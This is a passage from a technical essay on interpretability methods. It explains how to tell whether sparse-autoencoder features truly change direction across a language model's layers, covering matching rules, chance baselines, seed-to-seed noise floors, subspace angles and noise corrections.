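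Balagansky and colleagues also multiply each decoder vector by its latent's activation threshold, the level the latent's input must exceed for it to activate. These thresholds grow along with the residual stream, and including them improved the matches. But the distance between vectors then depends on length as well as angle. Two parallel vectors of lengths 1 and 1.5 are as far apart as two unit vectors at about 29°, so ranking pairs by this distance does not rank them by drift.

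A language model judged the matches by comparing the descriptions of paired latents. In Gemma 2, almost no pairs in the early layers had the same meaning, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. When matching started at layer 10, 12 or 20, similarity declined gradually but stayed substantial for about five layers.

Balagansky and colleagues attribute the early failure mainly to the SAEs rather than to rapid drift. The SAEs at layers 2 to 5 averaged 141, 59, 125 and 68 active latents per token. When they chose SAEs with more similar counts, the matched latents predicted the next layer's activations much better. Anyone comparing layers should therefore use SAEs with roughly equal sparsity before interpreting a failed match.

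### Pairing by activation

The alternative is to run text through the model and pair latents that are active on the same tokens. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 small in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*. They used 10 million tokens to compute the correlation for every pair of latents in adjacent layers, about 6 billion pairs. They had briefly tried cosine similarity between decoder vectors but dropped it, partly because the organisation of the residual stream might change with depth.

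They counted a latent as passed through if its activations correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of some latent at the next layer. A latent for the word "panic" passed this test from layer 0 to layer 5. But more than half of all latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers.

Those figures depend heavily on the 0.95 threshold. Balcells and colleagues chose it by showing an experimenter pairs of automatically generated descriptions and adjusting it until it separated equivalent features from similar ones. The threshold is strict. If a latent splits into two that each take half of its activation energy (its mean squared activation), its correlation with each is only about 0.71. The original latent then counts as having disappeared, although the next dictionary still covers every token it fired on.

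They also looked for the vanished latents in the SAE's reconstruction error at the next layer and found no sign of them. However, they searched along the old decoder direction. If a feature rotates by 53°, only 0.6 of its length lies along that direction, and at 90° none does, so the search could miss a feature that had drifted.

Activation matching needs a lot of text because most latents are rarely active. Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs fired together ten times or fewer in 2 million tokens, and 86% still did in 10 million. A correlation based on so few shared tokens may be spurious.

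*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) compares decoder rules with a more tolerant activation rule. For each latent, the activation rule takes the tokens on which the latent is most active and looks up the model's vectors for those tokens at one common layer. These vectors form a weighted cloud of points, and the distance between two latents is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud into the other. Two latents can therefore match without firing on exactly the same tokens. The table gives the percentage of sampled pairs that a language model judged to have similar meanings.

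| Rule | GPT-2, layers 5 and 6 | GPT-2, layers 5 and 11 | Gemma 2 2B, layers 12 and 13 | Gemma 2 2B, layers 12 and 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clouds | 68.2 | 23.2 | 58.6 | 33.6 |
| Nearest decoder direction | 66.2 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 10.0 |
| SAE Match | 55.6 | 22.2 | 17.2 | 6.6 |

The activation rules have a large lead in the Gemma columns, but the Gemma SAEs read MLP outputs, while the GPT-2 SAEs read the residual stream. No skip connection carries one MLP's output direction into the next MLP's output, so there is much less reason to expect a decoder rule to work there. In the residual stream, where most claims of drift arise, the nearest-direction rule did almost as well as the activation rules between adjacent layers. The judging may also favour activation rules, because the language model wrote its descriptions from the tokens that activate each latent.

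All the matching rules do worse when the layers are farther apart. Matching consecutive layers and chaining the results can in principle follow a feature whose direction changes gradually but by a large amount, but in practice errors accumulate. For GPT-2, chaining nearest-direction matches from layer 5 to layer 11 gave 7.8% similar pairs, compared with 20.0% for matching the two layers directly. If each of the six steps succeeded independently 66.2% of the time, the chain would succeed 8.4% of the time, so ordinary matching errors are enough to explain the result.

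### How the rule can hide the drift

Suppose that, of 100 features, 60 have a cosine of 0.9 with their old directions after moving from one layer to another, 20 have a cosine of 0.6, and 20 have a cosine of 0.2. Suppose too that every old direction has a cosine of 0.4 with the nearest unrelated latent. An analyst who pairs features by decoder cosine and then reports the cosines of the pairs gets the following.

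| Pairing | Pairs | Wrong pairs | Mean cosine | Lowest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| Nearest decoder direction | 100 | 20 | 0.74 | 0.4 |
| Nearest direction, cosine of at least 0.7 | 60 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

The nearest-direction rule pairs each of the 20 most rotated features with an unrelated one at a cosine of 0.4, so the measured cosine can't fall below 0.4 however far a feature rotates. Adding a cut-off removes the wrong pairs, but it also removes every feature that drifted substantially, and the analyst then reports that features hardly move. A cut-off of 0.7 would also have missed most of the strong causal links that Droste and colleagues found by ablation.

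If the analyst pairs the latents by activation before computing the cosines, the directions don't affect the pairing. As long as the features still fire on the same tokens, this gives the first row of the table.

Activation pairing still can't distinguish features that always occur together, and a narrow corpus makes this worse. If all the French in the corpus is legal text, a French latent at layer 8 may match a latent for legal language at layer 10. The low cosine between them would look like large drift. More varied text would separate the two. So wrong pairs tend to make drift look too small under a decoder rule and too large under an activation rule.

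### Three similarities that can disagree completely

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, set out how these measures relate. They compare SAEs trained at the same place in a model. Let latents $j$ and $k$ have unit decoder directions $d_j, d_k$ and activations $h_j, h_k$, and let $e_j$ be the change in the model's output when an experimenter removes latent $j$'s contribution. Write avg for the average over inputs and rms for the square root of the average squared size. The three similarities are then

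$$s_{\text{dec}} = d_j \cdot d_k, \qquad \rho_{\text{act}} = \frac{\operatorname{avg}(h_j h_k)}{\operatorname{rms}(h_j)\,\operatorname{rms}(h_k)}, \qquad s_{\text{caus}} = \frac{\operatorname{avg}(e_j \cdot e_k)}{\operatorname{rms}(e_j)\,\operatorname{rms}(e_k)}.$$

All three measures are cosine similarities. The first compares directions, the second activation patterns, and the third effects. The activation similarity resembles a correlation, but it doesn't subtract the means, so it can't be negative.

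Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity don't constrain each other, even when both latents belong to dictionaries that reconstruct perfectly. Suppose the activation vector is always $z\,g$, a varying amount $z$ of one direction $g$, and one latent fires for values of $z$ up to 2 while another fires for larger values. Both have the decoder direction $g$, so their decoder similarity is 1, but they never fire together, so their activation similarity is 0. The opposite happens when the vector is $z(g_1 + g_2)$, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ perpendicular, and each direction has its own latent. Both latents then have activation $z$, so their activation similarity is 1, but their decoder similarity is 0.

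The second construction is the main worry for drift, since an activation test would read it as one feature that had turned by 90°.

Causal similarity is more constrained. If the output responds linearly, with a fixed matrix $J$ giving the change in output for a change in the stream, then

$$s_{\text{caus}} = \rho_{\text{act}} \cdot \cos(Jd_j, Jd_k).$$

Causal similarity therefore can't exceed activation similarity. The same algebra holds between layers if each layer has its own $J$. To that approximation, latents that fire on different tokens can't have the same effects, so activation similarity is a sensible first filter. It isn't enough to establish a match, because the cosine on the right can take any value. For example, the directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if the first coordinate has no effect on the rest of the model, their effects on the output are exactly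 opposite.

Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs with 64 latents each on one layer of TinyStories-1M, a very small model, changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as shared if its best match in another SAE had a similarity of at least 0.7. The share was 1.1% by decoder cosine, while by activation similarity it was 28.7% on stories about families and 30.9% on stories about animals. The two activation figures come from the same SAEs, so they differ only because of the text.

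The gap between 1% and 30% arises partly because the two measures have different chance levels. On each token, 16 of the 64 latents are active, so the average latent fires on a quarter of tokens. Two unrelated latents that fire at that rate, at constant strength, have an activation similarity of 0.25, whereas unrelated decoder directions have cosines centred on 0. A cut-off of 0.7 is therefore easier to reach with activations, and each measure needs a cut-off based on its own chance level.

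A transport plan replaces the yes-or-no match with shares by dividing each latent's activation energy among the latents of the other SAE, sending as much as possible to similar ones. In one pair, which a one-to-one rule would simply record as a match, both latents responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan sent 98.75% of the first latent's energy to the second, but that energy made up only 54.76% of what the second received.

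### How good a match chance alone produces

Searching a large dictionary for the best match will turn up something even if no true match exists. For random directions in $d$ dimensions, a single cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and it exceeds $t$ with probability at most $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Among $F$ candidates, the expected number above $t$ is therefore at most $F e^{-dt^2/2}$. This falls to 1 at

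$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln F}{d}}.$$

For 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, the formula gives 0.16, slightly above the average best match of about 0.14. The best pair across two such dictionaries could reach about 0.22, because that search covers $F^2$ pairs. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) studies these extreme angles in general.

The chance level is much higher in small models. For 64 latents in the 64 dimensions of TinyStories-1M, the formula gives 0.36. Suvorikova and colleagues measured an average nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.435 in that model, so much of the agreement could come from picking the closest of 64 latents.

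The formula assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space, but real activations aren't. If 16,384 decoder directions lay mostly within 100 dimensions, the chance level would rise from 0.16 to 0.44. A component common to all the directions also raises it. If each direction has a component of 0.5 along one shared axis, any two have a cosine of around 0.25, even before searching for the best match.

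An empirical null deals with this by keeping the real dictionaries and changing only how their features are paired. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) does this for SAEs trained from different seeds. It shuffles the matches among 128 sampled latents, redrawing until no latent keeps its own. None of the shuffled pairs passed the test applied to the real pairs.

The right baseline depends on how the analyst paired the features. If the analyst matched them by activation, cosines between shuffled pairs are a fair comparison, because cosine played no part in the matching. Shuffled pairs give too low a baseline if the analyst matched by cosine, because a random pair in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of ±0.04, while the highest cosine among 16,384 random candidates is 0.14 to 0.16. The analyst then needs a baseline that includes the same search, for example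 by drawing artificial directions with the same covariance as the real decoder directions and finding the nearest latent to each.

For activation similarity, the equivalent is to pair each document's layer 8 activations with a different document's layer 10 activations and rerun the whole matching. Each latent stays as active as before, but any real tendency for latents across the two layers to fire together disappears.

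*LAYERSCOPE* (2026), which compares representations of text and video, turns such shuffles into a p-value. It shuffles which text belongs to which video 1,000 times, counts the number $b$ of shuffles that score at least as well as the true pairing, and computes $p = (1+b)/1001$. The smallest possible value is about 0.001, which is low enough to be convincing for one feature chosen in advance, but about 16 of 16,384 unrelated latents would reach it by chance.

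Beating this null shows only that two latents are related. Whether a cosine of 0.6 indicates drift also depends on how closely two SAEs trained on the same layer agree.

### Holding out text and counting the unmatched latents

It is safest to settle the pairs before looking at their decoder cosines. The analyst splits the text in half by document, since neighbouring tokens are too alike to count as independent. On the first half, they pair latents by the similarity of their activations and fix the cut-off for a match. On the second half, they recompute the similarity of those pairs and treat any that fall below the cut-off as unmatched. They compute the decoder cosines last. The cosines don't depend on the text, so splitting it doesn't stop an analyst who sees them early from choosing the cut-off that gives the tidier result.

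Both halves of the data need enough examples of rare features. For a French latent, both should contain plenty of French. Suvorikova and colleagues simulated a collection in which one document in 200 had a large effect on the estimates. Of 200 samples of 64 documents, 145 contained no such document, and the joint confidence intervals failed in all 145. It's also worth repeating the analysis on a second, non-overlapping set of latents, as *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* does.

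Unmatched latents belong in the denominator when calculating the share of features that kept their direction. Suppose that of 1,000 latents at layer 8, 400 have a match with a cosine of at least 0.8, 50 have a match with a lower cosine, and 550 have no match. Saying that 89% of matched features kept their direction would be true but misleading, because the share of all features that did so could be between 40% and 95%, depending on what happened to the 550. Some may have disappeared from the model, some may have split, and others may be missing from the second dictionary.

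It helps to weight the results by activation energy as well as counting latents, because the two measures can differ a lot. In GPT-2, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, Suvorikova and colleagues found that latents holding about 10% of the energy accounted for 28% to 40% of the measured disagreement between SAEs.

Finally, the analyst should run at least one activation rule and one decoder rule and publish both results. If both rules pair the layer-8 French latent with the same layer-10 latent, the cosine of 0.6 doesn't depend on the choice of rule. If the decoder rule picks the Romance-languages latent, with a cosine of 0.7, readers need to see both candidates and their activation similarities. Similarities of 0.9 for the French latent and 0.4 for the Romance-languages latent would favour the French pairing, even though its lower cosine implies more drift.

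## How much two dictionaries of the same layer disagree

Even after pairing the two French latents correctly, the analyst has to compare their cosine of 0.6 with the noise floor (the agreement between SAEs trained on the same layer) before treating it as evidence of drift.

### Measuring the noise floor

Measuring the floor takes several SAEs per layer. Suppose the analyst trains three on layer 8 and three on layer 10, all with the same width, sparsity and amount of text, and each from its own seed. That gives three pairs of SAEs within layer 8, three within layer 10 and nine between the layers. The analyst pairs latents by the same rule in all fifteen comparisons. The French latent's average cosine within each layer gives that layer's floor, and the analyst judges its average over the nine between-layer pairs against the two floors. (For labelled concepts, splitting the examples in half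 gives an equivalent floor.)

Using the same rule throughout matters because common measures of agreement give quite different numbers. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses three: the average of each latent's highest cosine, the share of latents whose highest cosine exceeds 0.7, and the share whose encoder and decoder weights give the same best match, with both cosines above 0.7. All three use absolute cosines, but a study of drift should keep the sign.

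SAEs for different layers should also start from different random seeds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed, according to the DeepMind interpretability team. Paulo and Belrose think the matches that Balagansky and colleagues found between Gemma 2 layers probably depend on the shared seed.

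A shared random starting point is a plausible explanation for this. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) reports that the training loss levels off early, while decoder directions are still near their random starting points. Suppose latent 500 starts from the same vector at both layers, and each copy ends up at a cosine of 0.8 with that vector. If the copies otherwise moved independently, their cosine with each other is about 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), even if the two layers have nothing in common.

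### How closely two seeds agree

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of them, and two with 32,768 latents, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Most latents had either a close counterpart or a fairly unrelated match. The share without a counterpart fell slowly as they trained more SAEs. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

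Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell with larger dictionaries and with more latents active at once, and rose with longer training. It was also lower for TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest activations on each token, than for ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, even at the same sparsity.

Smaller dictionaries of the residual stream can agree more closely than the 30% figure suggests. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on middle layers of four small models. The average best-match cosine between seeds was 0.79 for Pythia-70M, 0.80 for Pythia-160M, 0.75 for Pythia-410M and 0.76 for GPT-2 small. When they randomly rotated one dictionary of each pair, no latent had a match with a cosine of 0.7, so chance doesn't explain the agreement. But if the average between seeds is 0.76 at both layers being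 compared, a feature that doesn't move would still appear to turn by about 40°.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, also measured 0.80 for TopK SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using one-to-one matching. They found that the score depended strongly on how often a latent fires.

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Mean cosine between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
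| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

A single floor for the whole dictionary is therefore too high for rare latents and too low for common ones. For a French latent that fires 20 times per million tokens, the floor is near 0.74. This estimate is rough because the standard deviation within the latent's row is about 0.3. The latent's own agreement across seeds is a better floor if the analyst can measure it.

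Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ReLU SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. Differences in method could explain the conflict. Song and colleagues tuned each type of SAE for the highest agreement and averaged over all latents, including the many rarely active ones in the standard SAE. Paulo and Belrose compared types at matched sparsity and counted shared latents. I wouldn't rely on either ranking for a new model, because measuring the floor directly takes only a few more training runs.

 

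Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the features a model truly uses. Song and colleagues reply that high consistency is achievable and that researchers should report it routinely. They adapt a theorem showing that two dictionaries can differ only in the order and scale of their latents if reconstruction is perfect, every code has at most $k$ active latents, no two such codes produce the same vector, and the data are varied enough. Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly, so researchers still need a measured floor.

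Someone with only one SAE per layer can estimate which latents are likely to be reproducible. Lim and colleagues predicted reproducibility from six statistics of a single run, with an AUROC of 0.87 (the probability that a randomly chosen reproducible latent scores above an irreproducible one). Firing frequency alone gave 0.61. The best single predictor was crowding, which gave 0.82. Crowding is the average cosine between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded latents were more reproducible, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite.

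A latent in a crowded region might have been matched to a neighbour of its true counterpart, so the paper also compared activations. Matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match. These predictions rank latents by stability, but they don't provide the cosine needed for a noise correction.

### Which latents come back

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measures stability latent by latent. Its authors trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. They took one SAE as the anchor and checked each of its latents against the other 95. If $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction and $d_j^{(s)}$ are the directions in SAE $s$, the estimated reappearance probability is

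$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(s)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\},$$

which is the share of the other SAEs that contain a direction within about 46° of $d_i$.

The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. Roughly half reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 8% to 10% reappeared in at most 5%. This makes even a small number of seeds useful, because a latent with a reappearance probability of 0.95 appears in both of two further runs about 90% of the time, while one with a probability of 0.05 does so about 0.25% of the time.

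Removing a set of unstable latents changed reconstruction and next-token loss only slightly, while removing a quarter as many stable latents did much more damage. The unstable set was larger to allow for its latents' lower firing rate. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable ones. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

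The noise also fell with depth in GPT-2. With the same dictionary size, 22% of latents were unstable at layer 4, 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10. Features could therefore seem to drift faster in early layers when measured by raw cosines, even if they turn at the same rate throughout. Most latents with a close match at the next layer were stable, so a missing match may mean only that the SAE doesn't find that latent reliably.

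### When only the subspace is reproducible

An unstable latent isn't necessarily noise. Suppose the model uses a plane to represent several related properties of French text. One SAE might describe the plane with the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another with (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71, 0). Each latent's best match in the other SAE has a cosine of only 0.71, although both SAEs have found the same plane.

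*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tests this idea on artificial data with 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and 20 lay in a common plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared with a probability of about 0.25. Even so, the subspace the SAEs learned for these 20 features agreed across seeds better than chance.

In GPT-2, the subspace spanned by one run's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents of other runs. This is limited evidence that unstable latents occupy a particular region, because the subspaces were large. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the directions substantially use, was 59% to 65% of the 768 available. A random subspace of 460 dimensions would capture about 60% of the squared length of an average vector. However, a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions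 in one run worked almost as well on another, which suggests that they do occupy a particular region.

For latents like these, a claim of drift should be about the subspace, since the individual directions depend on the seed. Principal angles are the standard way to compare two subspaces. The smallest is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle available among vectors perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on. If the columns of $A$ and $B$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, then

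$$A^\top B = U\,\mathrm{diag}(\cos\theta_1, \cos\theta_2, \ldots)\,V^\top,$$

so the singular values of $A^\top B$ are the cosines of the principal angles. Choosing different axes within either subspace changes $U$ or $V$ but not the angles.

For the two SAEs above, both principal angles are 0°. Now suppose (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) span the French plane at layer 10. The principal angles between this plane and the layer-8 plane are 0° and 53°, so one direction in the plane has stayed the same and the perpendicular one has turned by 53°. These angles don't depend on which axes the SAEs learn within each plane.

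Principal angles between subspaces are informative only when the subspaces are small. For two random $m$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space, the average squared cosine is $m/d$. In 768 dimensions, that is 0.003 for planes but 0.6 for 460-dimensional subspaces, which must also share at least 152 dimensions. A sensible approach would be to group latents by their activations, fix the number of dimensions in advance, and use the principal angles between dictionaries trained with different seeds at the same layer as the floor for measuring drift across layers.

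### Correcting a cosine for noise

If a latent's direction does recur across seeds, the two floors can be used to estimate the cosine without noise. Let $u$ and $v$ be the true unit directions at layers 8 and 10. Each SAE's estimate is the true direction plus an error perpendicular to it:

$$\hat u = a\,u + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;e, \qquad \hat v = b\,v + \sqrt{1-b^2}\;f,$$

where $e$ and $f$ are unit vectors, and $a$ and $b$ are the cosines between the estimates and the true directions. For two seeds at layer 8,

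$$\hat u_1 \cdot \hat u_2 = a^2 + (1-a^2)\,e_1 \cdot e_2 \approx a^2,$$

because independent errors are almost perpendicular. The layer-8 floor $r_8$ therefore estimates $a^2$, and the layer-10 floor $r_{10}$ estimates $b^2$. Between the layers, every term containing an error is again close to zero, which leaves $\hat u \cdot \hat v \approx ab\,(u \cdot v)$. Hence

$$\text{observed cosine} \approx \text{true cosine} \times \sqrt{r_8\, r_{10}}.$$

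Statisticians use the same correction for correlations between noisy measurements.

Suppose the French latent's average cosine over the nine cross-layer pairs of SAEs is 0.62, and its floors are 0.80 at layer 8 and 0.72 at layer 10. Dividing 0.62 by √(0.80 × 0.72) gives about 0.82. The estimated turn is therefore about 35°, compared with the 52° implied by the raw cosine.

The estimated angle falls to 29° if both floors are 0.05 lower and rises to 40° if both are 0.05 higher. With only three seeds per layer, errors of that size are quite possible, so the analyst should report a range. The corrected cosine can also exceed 1, in which case no drift is detectable.

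Averaging the matched directions from several seeds makes the correction smaller. The average of $n$ estimates has a cosine of $\sqrt{nr/(1+(n-1)r)}$ with the true direction. With three seeds, this cosine rises from 0.89 to 0.96 at layer 8 and from 0.85 to 0.94 at layer 10. The uncorrected cosine between the layer 8 and layer 10 averages would then be about 0.74.

Song and colleagues' artificial data allow a rough check, because the true features are known. With 80 latents for 800 features, the mean cosine similarity with the true features was 0.75. If errors were independent between runs, the runs' agreement would be about 0.75², or 0.56. The measured agreement was 0.60.

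The prediction failed when the dictionary had 160 latents for only 80 features. The latents' cosine with the true features was 0.95, which predicts 0.90 between runs, but the measured value was 0.77. The comparison with the true features covers only the best 80 latents, while the comparison between runs also includes the surplus latents, whose role varies from run to run. Using 0.77 as the floor for the well-recovered latents would give an unmoved feature a corrected cosine of 1.17.

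### Where the correction fails

Two SAEs can agree because they share an error. Absorption, for example, can pull a general latent's direction the same way in every run. Suppose that 60% of an estimate's squared length lies along the true direction, 20% is an error common to all seeds at that layer, and 20% is specific to the seed. The same-layer floor is then a cosine of 0.80, of which only 0.60 comes from the true direction. If the true cosine between layers is 0.82 and the common errors at the two layers are unrelated, the observed cosine is 0.49. Dividing by 0.80 gives 0.62, or 52°, which is still far above the true angle of 35°.

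If both layers have the same error, for instance because their SAEs started from the same weights, the bias reverses. The observed cosine rises to 0.69, and the corrected angle falls to 30°.

Published floors are probably somewhat too high because Paulo and Belrose, Lim and colleagues, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* all kept the order of the training data the same across seeds. Lim and colleagues note that this likely makes latents easier to match. An analyst can avoid the problem by changing the data order, and preferably the text, along with the seed.

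SAEs trained from different seeds can agree and still miss real features, and adding seeds would not reveal a feature that every run misses. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while explaining about 71% of the variance.

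Another mistake is to compute the floor only on latents that already matched. Suppose half the latents match across seeds with a cosine of 0.9 and half with 0.3, and that nothing drifts. The average cosine is then 0.6 both within and between layers. If the analyst discards same-layer matches below 0.7, the floor rises to 0.9 and the corrected cosine between layers becomes 0.6/0.9 = 0.67, which looks like a rotation of 48°. The analyst must apply the same selection between layers as within them.

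The half of the latents that agree at a cosine of 0.3 shouldn't be corrected, because a cosine that low usually means the second SAE has no equivalent latent, not that it has a noisy copy. It is better to choose reproducible latents by their activations, correct only those, and report what share of the dictionary they make up.

### Frozen and warm-started dictionaries

The analyst can also avoid a second random start by freezing the layer-8 SAE and applying it to layer 10, or by starting training on layer 10 from the layer-8 weights (a warm start). Both methods keep the numbering of latents, so the analyst doesn't have to match latents between the layers.

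A frozen dictionary can't show a feature's direction changing, because the dictionary's own directions are fixed. If the French content at layer 10 is (1, 1.33), a frozen latent at (1, 0) can still fire, but it reconstructs only the first component, so the drift appears as reconstruction error in the second.

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, studied how SAEs go stale across versions of a model rather than across layers. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations, each on text written by the previous one, and trained control models on real text. SAEs from before this training reconstructed activations worse in the self-trained models than in the controls, and the gap grew over the generations. In Gemma, the effect was small at layer 5 and large at layer 19.

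They also analysed a simplified linear autoencoder that keeps the $k$ directions of greatest variance. Let $\Theta$ be the principal angles between the old and new subspaces, $\lambda_1 \ge \ldots \ge \lambda_d$ the variances along the new principal components, and $S$ the extra reconstruction error from keeping the old subspace. Then

$$(\lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1})\,\|\sin\Theta\|^2 \;\le\; S \;\le\; (\lambda_1 - \lambda_d)\,\|\sin\Theta\|^2.$$

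The reconstruction error depends on how far the subspace has moved. Rotating the axes within the subspace doesn't increase the error, so a frozen dictionary can keep reconstructing well while individual features change direction there.

Warm-starting the SAEs, by fine-tuning the old ones on each generation, removed most of the reconstruction gap. In Pythia-160M, it didn't fully restore the usefulness of individual latents. Classifiers that read only the best one, two or five latents still did worse than in the controls, but classifiers that read all of them did not, so the information was still there but spread over more latents. Gemma showed no such consistent loss. Gupte and colleagues' result means that good reconstruction after a warm start doesn't show that latent 500 still represents French.

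A warm start may also underestimate drift, since decoder directions tend to stay near where they begin. Korznikov and colleagues forced every direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting vector, which limits it to a turn of about 37°. In one type of SAE, explained variance fell only from 0.85 to 0.79. If a latent starts at its layer-8 direction and the true layer-10 direction is 53° away, it could stop after 37° and the SAE would still reconstruct well.

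Two more runs help interpret the result. Training the layer-8 SAE for longer on layer 8 shows how far directions move when the layer doesn't change, much as the real-text controls did for Gupte and colleagues. Training the layer-10 SAE on layer 8 shows whether the measured angle depends on the starting point.

An analyst can also reduce seed noise without tying one layer to the other. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* pools latents from several SAEs of one layer, removes near-duplicates and initializes a new SAE with the most reproducible ones. After tuning on about 2 million tokens, the new SAE explained about as much variance as an ordinary one. Using this method separately at layers 8 and 10 would give steadier directions at both, but the analyst would still need to repeat the pooling to measure how much dictionaries of the same layer still disagree.

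Using one dictionary doesn't make activations stable either. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the latents active on a noun with and without an adjective, as in "shovel" and "yellow shovel". Adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the noun's latents. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the network when the same SAE was applied there. Most of those were close to zero on the noun, not strongly suppressed.

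A French latent that is active at layer 8 and inactive at layer 10 may have dropped just below its threshold. Before treating this as a change between layers, the analyst should check how often small changes in wording turn the latent off at layer 8.

### Dictionaries of a model that has learned nothing

A readable description is weak evidence that a latent corresponds to something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe a sample of latents from each SAE, then scored how well the descriptions predicted where the latents fired. In many settings, particularly with larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random models. Scores fell to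 near chance only when the researchers replaced each token's input vector with new random noise every time the token appeared.

Layers with random weights can preserve structure that is already in the text. A token such as "bonjour" enters the network with the same vector each time, and the skip connection carries that vector forward. An SAE can therefore find a clear "bonjour" latent at several layers even though no block has learned anything about French.

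The variety of tokens that activate a latent is more informative. Heap and colleagues measured it by entropy, which is low when a latent fires on only one or a few different tokens. Entropy rose with depth in trained models but stayed low in random ones. Trained and random models also differ in how many SAE latents recur across seeds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found many such latents in SAEs of a trained GPT-2 but a far smaller share in SAEs of a GPT-2 with random weights, even though descriptions of the random model's latents could still score highly.

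An analyst studying drift can run the whole procedure, including the matching between layers and the noise correction, on a copy of the model with random weights. If that copy also produces interpretable French latents that match between layers 8 and 10 and turn by about 35°, neither the match nor the angle is evidence of anything the model learned about French.

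## How splitting, absorption and shrinkage imitate drift

Training more seeds doesn't remove errors that lower the training loss, because they appear in every run. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations well from few active latents, and the dictionary that does this best often doesn't match the model's features. If the best dictionaries for layers 8 and 10 deviate from those features in different ways, the French latent's direction changes between the layers even when the direction of the model's French feature doesn't.

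### Splitting: comparing a feature with a fragment of itself

A wide dictionary often has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single general latent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE for layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B in which one latent fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on those starting with a capital "L".

Suppose layer 8 has one French latent in direction $p$, while layer 10 has $n$ fragments of the form $0.6p + 0.8c_i$, where the $c_i$ are perpendicular to $p$ and to each other. Each fragment has a cosine of 0.6 with $p$. The closest direction to $p$ that all the fragments together can build has a cosine of

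$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64/n}},$$

which is 0.73 for two fragments, 0.83 for four and 0.95 for sixteen. So comparing $p$ with the span of the fragments removes much of the false turn, but with four fragments it still leaves 34°. (French news and French conversation, in the earlier example, averaged exactly to $p$ only because their own components cancelled.)

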